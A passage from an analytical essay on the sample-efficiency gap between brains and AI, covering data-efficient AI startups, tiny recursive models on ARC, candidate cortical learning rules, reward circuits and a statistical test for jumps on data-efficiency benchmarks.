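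The company is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That would make each FLOP cheaper without changing how many a learner needs, so it wouldn't favour any account of why brains learn from little data.

Smith also suspects, though he doesn't claim to know, that data-efficient models could be as large as today's or larger, because the brain uses more compute per token than current models do. A participant in the discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* likewise expects that whatever is missing for human-like learning will require more compute of some form. If they are right, Flapping Airplanes could achieve its goal and produce evidence for the capacity account.

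Core Automation has a more modest target. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. By Flapping Airplanes' estimate, that saving would still leave at least a thousandfold gap. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company says it is developing new learning algorithms and architectures and will start by automating its own research. The compute its agents use would then be part of the search. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports a first round of $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, and talks in May about another at roughly $4 billion. In August, Axios (2026) reported from a securities filing that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

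Several other new laboratories are looking for alternatives to scaling, though success at some of them wouldn't count as this signal. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March, and Mirendil raised $200 million in June. Flourish was reportedly raising about $500 million in May for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, but energy use depends on hardware as well as on how a model learns. Adaption Labs, which raised a $50 million seed round, wants models that adapt efficiently to the task at hand. Such a model could still need an enormous training run, which would exceed the signal's limits on data and compute. Adaption's co-founder Sara Hooker told Fortune (2026) that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year because the architecture is saturating.

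No public result from any of these laboratories comes near to meeting the six conditions.

### A near miss: the tiny recursive models

Much smaller projects came closest to a match, on a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published it in 2019 to test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. A typical puzzle shows two to five pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The same rule, such as "fill each closed shape with yellow" or "keep only the largest object", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the matching output exactly, usually within two attempts. Chollet intended the puzzles to need only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry. The ARC Prize organisation,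 which runs contests on the puzzles, keeps some of them hidden from developers. It added a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and the original became ARC-AGI-1.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, published in June 2025 by Guan Wang and colleagues at the startup Sapient Intelligence, describes a brain-inspired model (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two linked parts, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They trained HRM from random weights on about 1,000 puzzles, with no internet text. That October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than several of that year's large language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

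Both models work by repeatedly revising an answer. The network starts with a rough answer and some internal notes, processes them together with the puzzle, and produces a better answer and new notes. It repeats this many times with the same weights, so a tiny network can carry out a long calculation. Training TRM on ARC took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the chips performed at most about 10²¹ FLOP, a sixtieth of Byrnes's estimate for an upbringing.

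When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 40% to 32%. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the score hardly changed when the testers replaced the two-part design, the part of the model that most resembled a theory of the brain, with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Repeated revision, especially during training, mattered much more.

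The audit also showed that the model depended on augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. Wang and colleagues rotated, reflected and recoloured each puzzle to make about 1,000 versions of it, so 960 puzzles became nearly a million. ARC Prize found that 300 versions of each did almost as well. Eight orientations and 9! ways of swapping the nine colours other than black allow about 2.9 million versions of a single puzzle. Training on these copies teaches the network that a rule doesn't depend on the grid's orientation or colours. This is a prior, and the programmers supplied it in a few lines of code. They knew it would help because they share the intuitions of the people who designed the puzzles.

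HRM also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on, though not on the test answers, and it learned a separate label for each puzzle. It therefore couldn't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a person can start on one immediately.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, which Keya Hu and colleagues published in November 2025, made the role of built-in assumptions more explicit. They treated each puzzle as turning one picture into another. They placed the grids on a larger canvas, gave the network each patch's two-dimensional position, and trained it on shifted and rescaled copies. Together, these visual assumptions roughly doubled the accuracy of an 18-million-parameter model that also started from random weights. Averaging it with a second type of network raised the score to 60.4%, about the average for people who have attempted the puzzles.

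| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 32% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.7% | 40% | 7.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, one network | 18 million | 54.5% | not tested | 8.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, two networks | 73 million | 60.4% | not tested | 11.1% |

Hu and colleagues also generated extra training examples with programs that Michael Hodel had written by hand, one for each of the 400 public training puzzles. These programs put human knowledge into the training data. Before answering a test puzzle, the model trained again on altered copies of that puzzle's few examples, which adds computation per example, as the capacity account would suggest.

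These models pass the conditions on random weights and larger models, and ARC Prize's tests provide partial outside replication. The models fail on breadth because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate ones for ARC, Sudoku and mazes, and none of them can read a sentence or play the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of the benchmark. They also seem unlikely to improve with scale, since a four-layer TRM did worse on Sudoku than the two-layer one, which she attributed to overfitting. They did not match frontier models either. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, and large models have improved greatly since.

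The tiny models are slight evidence against the strongest costly-prior view because, as with the cellular automata, somebody wrote down a useful prior with little effort. But under all three accounts, a small network can do well on one family of puzzles when its designers understand that family, so the Bayes factor between the accounts is close to 1.

### How much the absence of a match should count

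No small laboratory has matched frontier models with little data and compute so far, but this is weak evidence against the compact-algorithm account. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes powerful, so we would expect no match today even if he is right. The investors aren't expecting quick results either. Cahn writes of research projects that may take five to ten years.

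The absence of a match will become stronger evidence against the compact-algorithm account as time passes and more people search. Suppose the chance that somebody achieves a valid match by 2035 is 0.6 if the account is true and 0.05 if it is false, and that everyone who succeeds publishes. If nobody has published a match by then, the account's probability falls from 20% to about 10%. A well-funded search that finds nothing is also more informative than a poorly funded one. But Byrnes could reply that the new laboratories were looking in the wrong places, and their stated plans are too vague for outsiders to judge whether that is true.

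A successful laboratory might also keep quiet, to protect its lead or because it considers the method dangerous. If only half of the successes became public, the probabilities of seeing a match by 2035 would fall to 0.3 and 0.025, and not seeing one would lower the account's probability to about 15% instead of 10%. The chance of secrecy depends on the laboratory. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology eventually, so it needs to convince customers, and in January its founders said they would build in public and release research soon. But NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in another startup directory, describes the company as in stealth about its research directions. A company can also advertise a capable model and keep its training method secret, so that outsiders cannot check the apparent match against the conditions.

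Partial results are likely to come before a full match. A general model that needed a hundredth of the usual data would be useful evidence even if it were well behind the frontier, as long as the laboratory also published its compute use. The compute figure matters because the compact-algorithm and capacity accounts differ on whether compute would fall along with data.

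## Second signal: neuroscientists identify a simple learning rule in the cortex

A learning rule describes how the strength of a synapse changes with the activity around it. Under the best-known one, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. If neuroscientists announced that they had found the cortex's learning rule, news reports would probably merge four claims that need separate evidence.

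| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform anatomy: the cortex has much the same circuit everywhere | Maps of cell types and wiring from many areas that differ only in detail, and experiments in which one area takes over another's work | Mixed |
| One rule: all cortical synapses change in the same way | Recordings of individual synapses while animals learn, from several areas and cell types, with one formula predicting changes that nobody used to fit it | Against the claim in its strict form |
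| Explained behaviour: the rule accounts for what animals learn | Correct predictions of which neurons will change as an animal acquires a skill, and a failure to learn when experimenters block the rule | Simple tasks only |
| Machine efficiency: a computer running the rule learns as efficiently as a brain | A program that starts from random connections and matches people on unfamiliar tasks, with all its data and compute counted | None |

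Only the claim about machine efficiency bears strongly on AI. The other three could be true even if the brain learns quickly for some other reason, such as its size or its inherited drives.

Discovering a simple rule could eventually make the compact-algorithm account less likely. In the earlier illustration, the discovery had a Bayes factor of 1.5 and raised the account's probability from 20% to 27%. Engineers might then run the rule on modest hardware, starting from random connections, and find that it learns badly. If that result has a probability of 0.2 under the compact-algorithm account and 0.8 otherwise, the account's probability falls to about 9%, less than half its original value.

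### How uniform the cortex is

Byrnes's argument that the cortex is the source of human intelligence relies partly on the cortex being uniform. The most striking evidence for this uniformity comes from rewired ferrets. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported redirecting ferrets' optic fibres, soon after birth, into the hearing pathway of one hemisphere. They trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. Their auditory cortex had learned to process visual input, though less sharply than a normal visual cortex does. Similarly, people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille, and they make mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupt it.

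These findings show that one kind of tissue can learn from different senses, but not that all areas of the cortex are identical. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute measured gene activity in about 24,000 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, one visual and one involved in planning movements. They found 133 cell types. Most types of inhibitory cell, which quieten their neighbours, appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory cell, which carry signals between areas, appeared in only one. That looks like a shared plan with local modifications, and nobody knows how much they matter for learning.

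Areas with the same anatomy may also receive different training signals. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* points out that the basal ganglia, deep structures central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe but mostly not to the lobes that process the senses, with the exception of one visual area, the inferotemporal cortex. The post argues that reward would train perception poorly because it contains so little information, just as a writer improves slowly if told only that each essay was bad. A single learning rule could therefore operate throughout the cortex even if different areas learn from different feedback.

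### Credit assignment

When a child reaches for a cup and misses, billions of synapses contributed to the movement. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of them should change, and in which direction. One simple method is to vary all the synapses slightly at random and keep the changes if the result improves. This works in small networks, but in a large one the effect of any single synapse is hard to detect among the effects of all the others.

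Backpropagation, the method that nearly all modern AI uses, solves the problem by calculating every connection's share of the blame. In a network of layers, the activity a of layer l depends on the layer before it:

a_l = f(W_l a_{l−1})

Here W_l holds the connection strengths and f is a simple curve applied to each neuron's total input. After comparing the output with the correct answer, the program works backwards:

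δ_l = f′ · (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1})

ΔW_l = −η δ_l a_{l−1}ᵀ

Here δ measures how much the final error would grow if a neuron received slightly more input, f′ is the slope of the curve, and η sets the size of each change. Each connection changes in proportion to the δ of its receiving neuron and the activity of its sending neuron. The backward pass takes only about as much computation as one or two forward passes, regardless of how many connections there are. This makes gradient descent, the practice of repeatedly making small changes that reduce the error, practical for networks with trillions of connections.

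The brain would have trouble doing the same calculation. The term W_{l+1}ᵀ sends blame backwards through the same connection strengths that carried activity forwards, but a synapse transmits in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of synapses with matching strengths. Each layer also has to wait for the layer above before it can calculate its blame, and the program stops processing inputs in the meantime, whereas an animal keeps seeing and moving. Blame can be positive or negative and has to be fairly precise, while neurons communicate mainly by firing or not firing.

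None of these objections is conclusive. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that, in small networks, fixed random feedback connections can replace ones that match the forward connections, because the forward connections gradually align with them. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone raises the possibility that the brain uses "crappy versions of backprop" that reach through only a few layers. The candidates below are mostly attempts to get the benefits of backpropagation from information available at each synapse.

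### Rules that let the network settle first

In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the layer below it. Separate error neurons represent the difference between the prediction and what happened:

ε_l = x_l − W_l f(x_{l+1})

Here x is activity and W_l holds the connections that carry predictions down. When an input arrives, the neurons first adjust their activity to make all the errors as small as possible. Only then do the connections change, by

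ΔW_l = η ε_l f(x_{l+1})ᵀ

Each synapse changes based only on the error on one side of it and the activity on the other. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that, under certain conditions, these changes closely approximate those of backpropagation.

The best-known experiment supporting predictive coding is by Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener (2012). Mice ran in front of a virtual scene that moved at their running speed. When the experimenters briefly froze the scene, some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly, as neurons that signal a prediction error should. The experiment doesn't show that these responses change any synapses, and many other theories also allow for surprise signals.

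Predictive coding has been hard to scale to deep networks. Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found in 2024 that it matched backpropagation in image networks of about five to seven layers but did worse as the networks got deeper. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of more than 100 layers by choosing the starting connection strengths and step sizes more carefully, though only on simple image tasks.

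Prospective configuration uses the same kind of network and has the most direct claim to sample efficiency of the candidates. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues described it in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. The network's activity first settles into the pattern it should produce after learning, and the connections then change to preserve that pattern. Backpropagation works in the opposite order, changing the connections first and the activity as a result.

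The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear stops it hearing the water, but it still smells the salmon. Backpropagation weakens the connections that both expectations share, so the bear becomes less inclined to expect salmon. If the network's activity settles before its connections change, the settled activity reflects this side effect, and the same update strengthens the smell's own connections to compensate. In simulations, networks that learned this way did better than backpropagation when they had few examples, saw each one once, or faced a changing task. They also reproduced patterns from several published experiments on people and animals. But the networks were small, and other rules might reproduce the same patterns. A brain could gain from less interference between memories without coming close to a 100,000-fold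 saving in data.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, also relies on settling. The network settles once with only the input present. A weak force then nudges the output toward the correct answer, and the network settles again. For a connection between neurons i and j, the change is

ΔW_ij ∝ (1/β)(s_i^β s_j^β − s_i^0 s_j^0)

where β is the strength of the nudge, s^0 is activity after the first settling and s^β is activity after the second. As β approaches zero, the change becomes the same as gradient descent's. Axel Laborieux and colleagues reached an 11.7% error rate in 2021 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, which was close to what backpropagation achieved in the same network. Later versions also matched it on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The standard form needs connections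 of equal strength in both directions, and no experiment has caught the cortex comparing two settled states.

Target propagation sends back desired activity instead of blame. An additional set of connections, g, learns to run each layer approximately in reverse. In the version that Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues published in 2015, the target for a layer is

t_{l−1} = a_{l−1} + g(t_l) − g(a_l)

and each layer changes its connections to bring its activity closer to its target. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and other biologically motivated methods on full-sized ImageNet photographs in 2018. The methods got more than 90% of the images wrong, compared with about 70% for backpropagation in the same restricted network. Maxence Ernoult and colleagues later brought target propagation close to backpropagation on the shrunken images by training the reverse connections better. To tell target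 propagation from its rivals in a living brain, experimenters would need to find out whether feedback to a neuron represents the activity it should have or the amount by which it is wrong.

### Error signals in dendrites

The rules described so far mostly leave open where in a neuron the teaching signal would arrive. The structure of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, suggests a natural place for it. Their basal dendrites, the short branches near the cell body, receive much of the input coming up from the senses. Their apical dendrites reach toward the surface of the cortex, where many connections from higher areas arrive. A neuron could therefore receive information in one place and corrections in another without interrupting its processing.

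Alexandre Payeur and colleagues turned this idea into a rule in 2021. Feedback to the apical dendrites makes a neuron more likely to fire a burst, a rapid group of spikes, instead of a single spike. The rule is

ΔW_ij = η (B_i − P_i E_i) a_j

where E_i counts the neuron's firing events, B_i counts those that were bursts, P_i is its recent average proportion of bursts, and a_j is the activity of the sending neuron. More bursts than usual strengthen the active synapses, and fewer weaken them. Payeur and colleagues trained networks on photographs, including ImageNet, with a simplified version. It worked well only if another process kept the feedback connections aligned with the forward ones.

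In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT described the closest test in a living animal, which used a brain–computer interface. Mice rotated a striped pattern with two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward the rewarded angle and activity in the other turned it away, so the researchers knew exactly what each neuron contributed, which nobody knows in an ordinary task. The researchers recorded calcium signals, an indicator of electrical activity, from the cell bodies and apical dendrites of the same neurons.

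The difference between signals in the dendrite and the cell body contained information about reward and error. Its sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to, and it predicted how the neuron's activity would change with learning. Disrupting these signals with light impaired learning. This is good evidence that the cortex can send different corrections to different neurons, and against the idea that a single broadcast reward signal drives all learning. It doesn't show which formula the synapses followed, or whether corrections can pass back through several successive areas. Backpropagation, target propagation and the burst rule all predict individual corrections, so the result does little to distinguish them.

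The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has clearer error signals than the cortex. Its climbing fibres reach the large output neurons and fire after mistakes. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* discusses a proposal by Bouvier and colleagues in which a synapse weakens only if a climbing fibre fires both during a random variation in the movement and after the resulting error. With only one of these signals, the synapse strengthens or stays the same. The paper also notes that recordings from animals learning eye movements don't support the proposal. The cerebellum's learning rule has still not been found, even though its error signal is identifiable and its circuit is much more regular than the cortex's.

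### Learning from one event

Behavioural time-scale plasticity differs more from backpropagation than any of the other candidates. Hebb's rule needs two neurons to be active at nearly the same moment, and experimenters usually have to repeat the pairing many times. Here the trigger is a plateau potential, a long electrical event in a neuron's outer dendrites, which strengthens inputs that were active seconds before or after it. A rough version is

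Δw_i = η Σ k(t_i − t_plateau)

where the sum covers the times t_i at which input i was active, and k is a curve several seconds wide. The amount of change also depends on how strong the synapse already was.

Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported the key experiments in 2017. They recorded from the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, while mice ran along a track. A single event could turn a silent neuron into a place cell, which fires at one location. In brain slices, five pairings of weak input with a plateau strengthened a synapse substantially. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes the plateau as an instructive signal that occurs when an animal explores somewhere new or when a place is especially important to its task. The curve k is lopsided, so the rule may also help a neuron learn to anticipate a location.

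One-shot learning is the most attractive property on this list for sample efficiency. Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass showed in a 2025 simulation that a simple version of the rule can build a memory that recalls a whole pattern from part of it after one exposure. But remembering a place is much easier than learning a general skill, and language models can already store text word for word. The rule also doesn't explain what determines when a plateau should happen, which is the harder question. The best evidence for the rule comes from the hippocampus, not the six-layered cortex, and nobody has used it to train a large general model.

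### Different rules in different parts of one neuron

Most of what neuroscientists know about these rules comes from slices of brain tissue, in which they can stimulate a synapse in a precise, repeated pattern. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* calls it unclear whether these findings hold in living animals, where neurons respond differently each time. A study in a behaving animal is therefore better evidence than many slice experiments.

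Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) provided one in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*. They imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a movement, returning to the same synapses over the course of training. They looked at pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the surface. On the apical dendrites, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active together with its neighbours. On the basal dendrites, it tended to strengthen if it was active when the neuron itself fired. In shorthand,

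apical: Δw_i ∝ a_i × (activity of nearby synapses)

basal: Δw_i ∝ a_i × (the neuron's own spikes)

When they then blocked the neurons' spikes, synapses on the basal dendrites strengthened less, while those on the apical dendrites strengthened as before. This suggests the difference is not a coincidence of timing.

*Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) had reported a related contrast in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, neurons' responses to it grew in their apical tufts but not in their basal dendrites. The experiment measured the response of whole branches, so it couldn't reveal a rule for single synapses. It does suggest that the difference between apical and basal dendrites isn't limited to movement or the motor cortex.

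Taken literally, then, the claim that all cortical synapses follow one rule is wrong. The result is a smaller problem for the idea of a simple rule, because two short rules are hardly more complicated than one, and they might even be one rule operating under different conditions. In a 2018 abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Christian Ebner and colleagues described a rule with three signalling pathways that depends on the local voltage. In a simulated layer 5 neuron with realistic branches, it reproduced the results of several apparently conflicting experiments. Voltage differs between branches, so the same chemistry can produce different outcomes. The model came seven years before the motor cortex recordings, and the next step is to test whether it predicts them without further adjustment.

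In his university's press release, quoted by the science news site Labroots (2025), Komiyama says that the discovery fundamentally changes our understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment. That claim goes beyond the data, because neither rule contains an error term, so neither explains how information about a failed movement reaches a synapse in the motor cortex. The apical rule could bring in that information if feedback synapses cluster on the same branch, but the experiment didn't test this. A release reprinted in Technology Networks' *Neurons Use Multiple Plasticity Rules for Learning Behavior* suggests that giving artificial neurons several rules might improve AI, but it offers no evidence that they would learn from less data.

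Learning also changes parts of the circuit other than excitatory synapses. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* reports that, over two weeks of tracking in the mouse hippocampus, fear learning rearranged inhibitory synapses on the dendrites and stabilised those where the neuron starts its spikes. Learning can also change how easily an entire dendritic branch responds, according to the review *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, which lists reports from the motor and auditory cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. A complete description of cortical learning may therefore be a short list of interacting rules. The list would still fit easily in the genome, but researchers would have to find every rule and balance them correctly before a simulation learned well.

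### A simple rule with elaborate teachers

On the costly-prior reading, evolution may have found a simple learning rule early and searched mostly over cell types, long-distance wiring, and the drives that determine what the rule learns. Marblestone gives the most developed version of this view in his *Asterisk* essay "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience." He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals. Language models learn mostly from one simple objective, predicting the next token. He suspects the brain has many objectives, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages.

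He adopts Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing little and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired and generates rewards and reflexes. It also does its own crude sensory processing. For instance, the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, detects faces and approaching threats before the cortex has learned to recognise either.

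The genome can't contain a reward for impressing a colleague, because it contains no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a small dark thing skitters over a child's arm and she flinches. An assessor that predicts flinches will learn to use some of the cortex's neurons for spiders, because they were active just before she flinched. Later the word "spider" activates the same neurons, and she feels uneasy with no spider in sight. In this way, a few primitive detectors can become linked to ideas that didn't exist when the detectors evolved.

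Innate signals can also reduce the data needed for perception. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which a simulated infant has a built-in detector for things that make other things move. These are usually hands, so the detector labels hands without any adult's help and replaces a large set of labelled pictures. People tend to look at what they are handling, so the learner can then work out where someone is looking. Young songbirds do something similar when they store a tutor's song and practise against it. Their dopamine neurons signal how close each note came, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate.

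Marblestone's anatomical evidence comes from a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He reasons that hardwired circuits need many distinct cell types so that each cell can connect to the right partner, while a learning circuit can repeat the same few types. The evidence is suggestive, but these regions also control breathing, body temperature and sleep, and a count of cell types can't show how many of them help an animal learn from less data. In the interview he calls the importance of training signals a hunch, and in his essay he writes that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details.

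All of this could take little code to specify. Patel suggests in the interview that a reward function might need only about one line, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Byrnes has guessed that the human reward circuits would need tens of thousands of lines. Either figure is a small fraction of the million or more lines that a tenth of the genome could hold. But the effects of a bad reward function might appear only after years of life, so evolution could need a very long search to get ten thousand lines right.

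Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone is using, doesn't think rewards explain the gap between people and machines. In the discussion under *We need a field of reward function design*, he says that people can do many things LLMs can't, such as founding and running a company, "but not because of their reward functions". He thinks a machine far more capable than any person could have quite a simple reward function. To him, rewards matter enormously because they determine which goals a system ends up pursuing. If AlphaZero got a point for losing at Othello, it would become superb at losing, with the rest of its program unchanged.

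The Othello example shows that rewards can change what a learner becomes good at without changing how powerful it is, but it leaves open whether they affect how much experience the learner needs. AlphaZero played 40 million games, and every one ended in a clear win, loss or draw. A child gets few such results, and in the earlier case of Montezuma's Revenge, an added reward for novelty could determine whether an agent made any progress. Byrnes could fairly answer that curiosity is easy to program. So the two men differ on whether a few general drives are enough, or whether peculiar ones, such as an infant's interest in eyes and voices, account for much of the reduction in the experience a child needs.

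Researchers could test that question without any discovery about synapses. They could raise copies of one learner in the same simulated childhood, some with curiosity alone and others with a large set of drives modelled on infants. They would measure how much experience each copy needed to learn skills that the drives did not target, such as arithmetic or the use of an unfamiliar tool. If the larger set of drives reduced the experience needed by 10%, the result would support Byrnes. If it reduced it a hundredfold, it would be very hard to maintain that the cortical algorithm is the main explanation.

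Even if the saving is large, engineers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, because they might be able to copy the result. Marblestone wants neuroscientists to map the whole mouse brain, partly to find out how the steering circuits work. He expects this to require very large projects and take more than a few years. A map of the hypothalamus might therefore be more useful for AI than the cortex's learning rule.

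He also thinks human ancestors didn't need a new cortex. Enlarging an existing one takes few genetic changes, much as giving a transformer eight layers instead of six takes little extra code. He leans toward thinking that the potential was already there, and that new social instincts made a bigger learner worth having, since a child who can learn spear-making from an elder gains more from a large cortex than one who has to work it out alone. This explains the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and people at least as well as Byrnes's account. He admits he isn't an expert on the counter-evidence, which includes Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that primate brains pack in neurons more efficiently than rodent brains as they grow.

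### Why the cortex's rule need not beat gradient descent

Knoche gives a reason to expect little from the synaptic rule even if neuroscientists find it. Evolution had to work with cells that are noisy and imprecise, act at different times and have access only to local information. The candidate rules are attempts to assign credit under those limits. A GPU has none of them, since it can store every connection strength exactly, send errors back through the same numbers and synchronise all its layers. Without the limits, the rule may simply reduce to gradient descent.

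The settling rules show how much compute the limits can add. If a predictive coding network takes 20 steps to settle, and each step requires about as much arithmetic as one forward and one backward pass, the network uses about 20 times as much compute per example as backpropagation. To match backpropagation's total compute, it would have to learn the same skill from a twentieth of the examples. The simulations of prospective configuration showed gains over backpropagation in small networks, but nobody has demonstrated a saving that large on a large general task. Physical devices that settle by themselves, such as analogue circuits, could change this comparison, but Byrnes's estimate assumes a gaming GPU.

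Engineers have also searched hard for better optimisers, the methods that turn gradients into changes to a network's connections. Knoche recalls a long period in which new optimisers kept beating the standard one, Adam, on some narrow test. Yet Adam, now more than ten years old, is still widely used for leading models. Newer methods such as Muon bring real improvements, but these are far smaller than the gap in sample efficiency.

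This argument is strong against a new synaptic rule but weaker against Byrnes, whose claim is about the whole algorithm. He thinks the brain learns continuously, builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. A system could do all that while using backpropagation to adjust its connections. Marblestone suggests another difference that doesn't depend on the synaptic rule. A language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, whereas an area of cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. It could infer a sound from a sight, or a past cause from a present effect, without separate training for each. If that is how the cortex learns so much from each experience, neuroscientists could discover the rule its synapses follow and still not know why it needs so little data.

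Engineers with a complete account of a cortical circuit could distinguish between these possibilities by building it twice, once with the cortex's own learning rule and once with backpropagation, keeping the wiring, training signals, data and compute the same. If only the version with the cortex's rule learned quickly, the rule would explain the difference, and this would strongly support the compact-algorithm account. If both learned quickly, the explanation would be the wiring or the training signals, and researchers could remove those one at a time to see which ones the learner needed.

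## Third signal: steady or sudden gains on data-efficiency benchmarks

A discovery about the cortex could take years to interpret, but contests that limit data already produce dated scores that anyone can plot. The compact-algorithm account is the only one of the three that predicts a sudden leap in these scores along with a fall in compute. Such a leap is hard to tell from ordinary progress, because a record can also jump when an entrant buys more computer time, when the organisers change the scoring, or when an entrant is the first to bring in a technique already established elsewhere.

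### A test for a jump

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the amount of data, and list every record with its date, score and compute.
2. Put the score in units where equal steps are about equally hard. Prediction error in nats is already a logarithm and can stay as it is. For a percentage p, use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which treat a rise from 1% to 2% like a rise from 50% to 67%.
3. Fit a straight line through the earlier records against the logarithm of compute. If every entrant uses the same compute, fit it against the date.
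4. Predict the new record from the line, and ask whether it misses by more than the earlier scatter can explain.
5. If it does, find the cause by removing the new ingredient and repeating the run with the same compute.

For step 4, the range that should contain 95% of new records is the predicted value plus or minus

t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of earlier records, s is their typical distance from the line, x is the logarithm of the new record's compute, and x̄ is the average of the earlier values xᵢ. The multiplier t is about 2.4 for eight records and approaches 2 as the number of records grows. The last term widens the range when the new record used far more compute than any earlier one.

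### NanoGPT Slowrun

The clearest series to test comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest that began in February. Entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text, which happens to be close to the number of words a child hears by age twelve. The model with the lowest prediction error on unseen text wins. One track allows almost unlimited compute. The table gives that track's main records, with compute calculated from the reported running times and numbers of Nvidia H100 chips.

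| Date (2026) | Main change | H100-hours | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model of 2.7 billion parameters | 6 | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, predictions averaged | 54 | 3.264 |
| 4 March | Changes to the architecture | 57 | 3.185 |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the one before it | 128 | 3.126 |
| 13 March | Ten models, with some layers run repeatedly | 309 | 3.089 |
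| 19 March | Larger models and more repetition of layers | 704 | 3.045 |
| 31 March | Twenty models | 1,470 | 3.024 |
| 23 April | More models, new attention method and optimiser | 2,176 | 3.001 |

At the launch, Q Labs reported that its first model was 2.4 times as data-efficient as a standard speed-focused recipe. On 19 March it announced that it had reached ten times the standard efficiency. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, had matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. Plotted against the date, this fourfold improvement in three weeks looks like the sudden gain that the compact-algorithm account predicts.

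Plotted against compute, it doesn't. A line through the eight records before that announcement (three of them not in the table) is

error = 3.55 − 0.19 · log₁₀(H100-hours)

At 704 hours the line predicts an error of 3.01, with a 95% range of 2.93 to 3.09. The actual record was 3.045, slightly worse than predicted but well inside the range. Leaving out the first model, which used far less compute than the rest, moves the prediction only to 3.02. The two later records were each 0.07 to 0.09 nats worse than the line, so the return on extra compute was shrinking. Eight records are a small sample, and a list of records leaves out failed attempts, so the true scatter is probably larger, which makes a jump even harder to claim.

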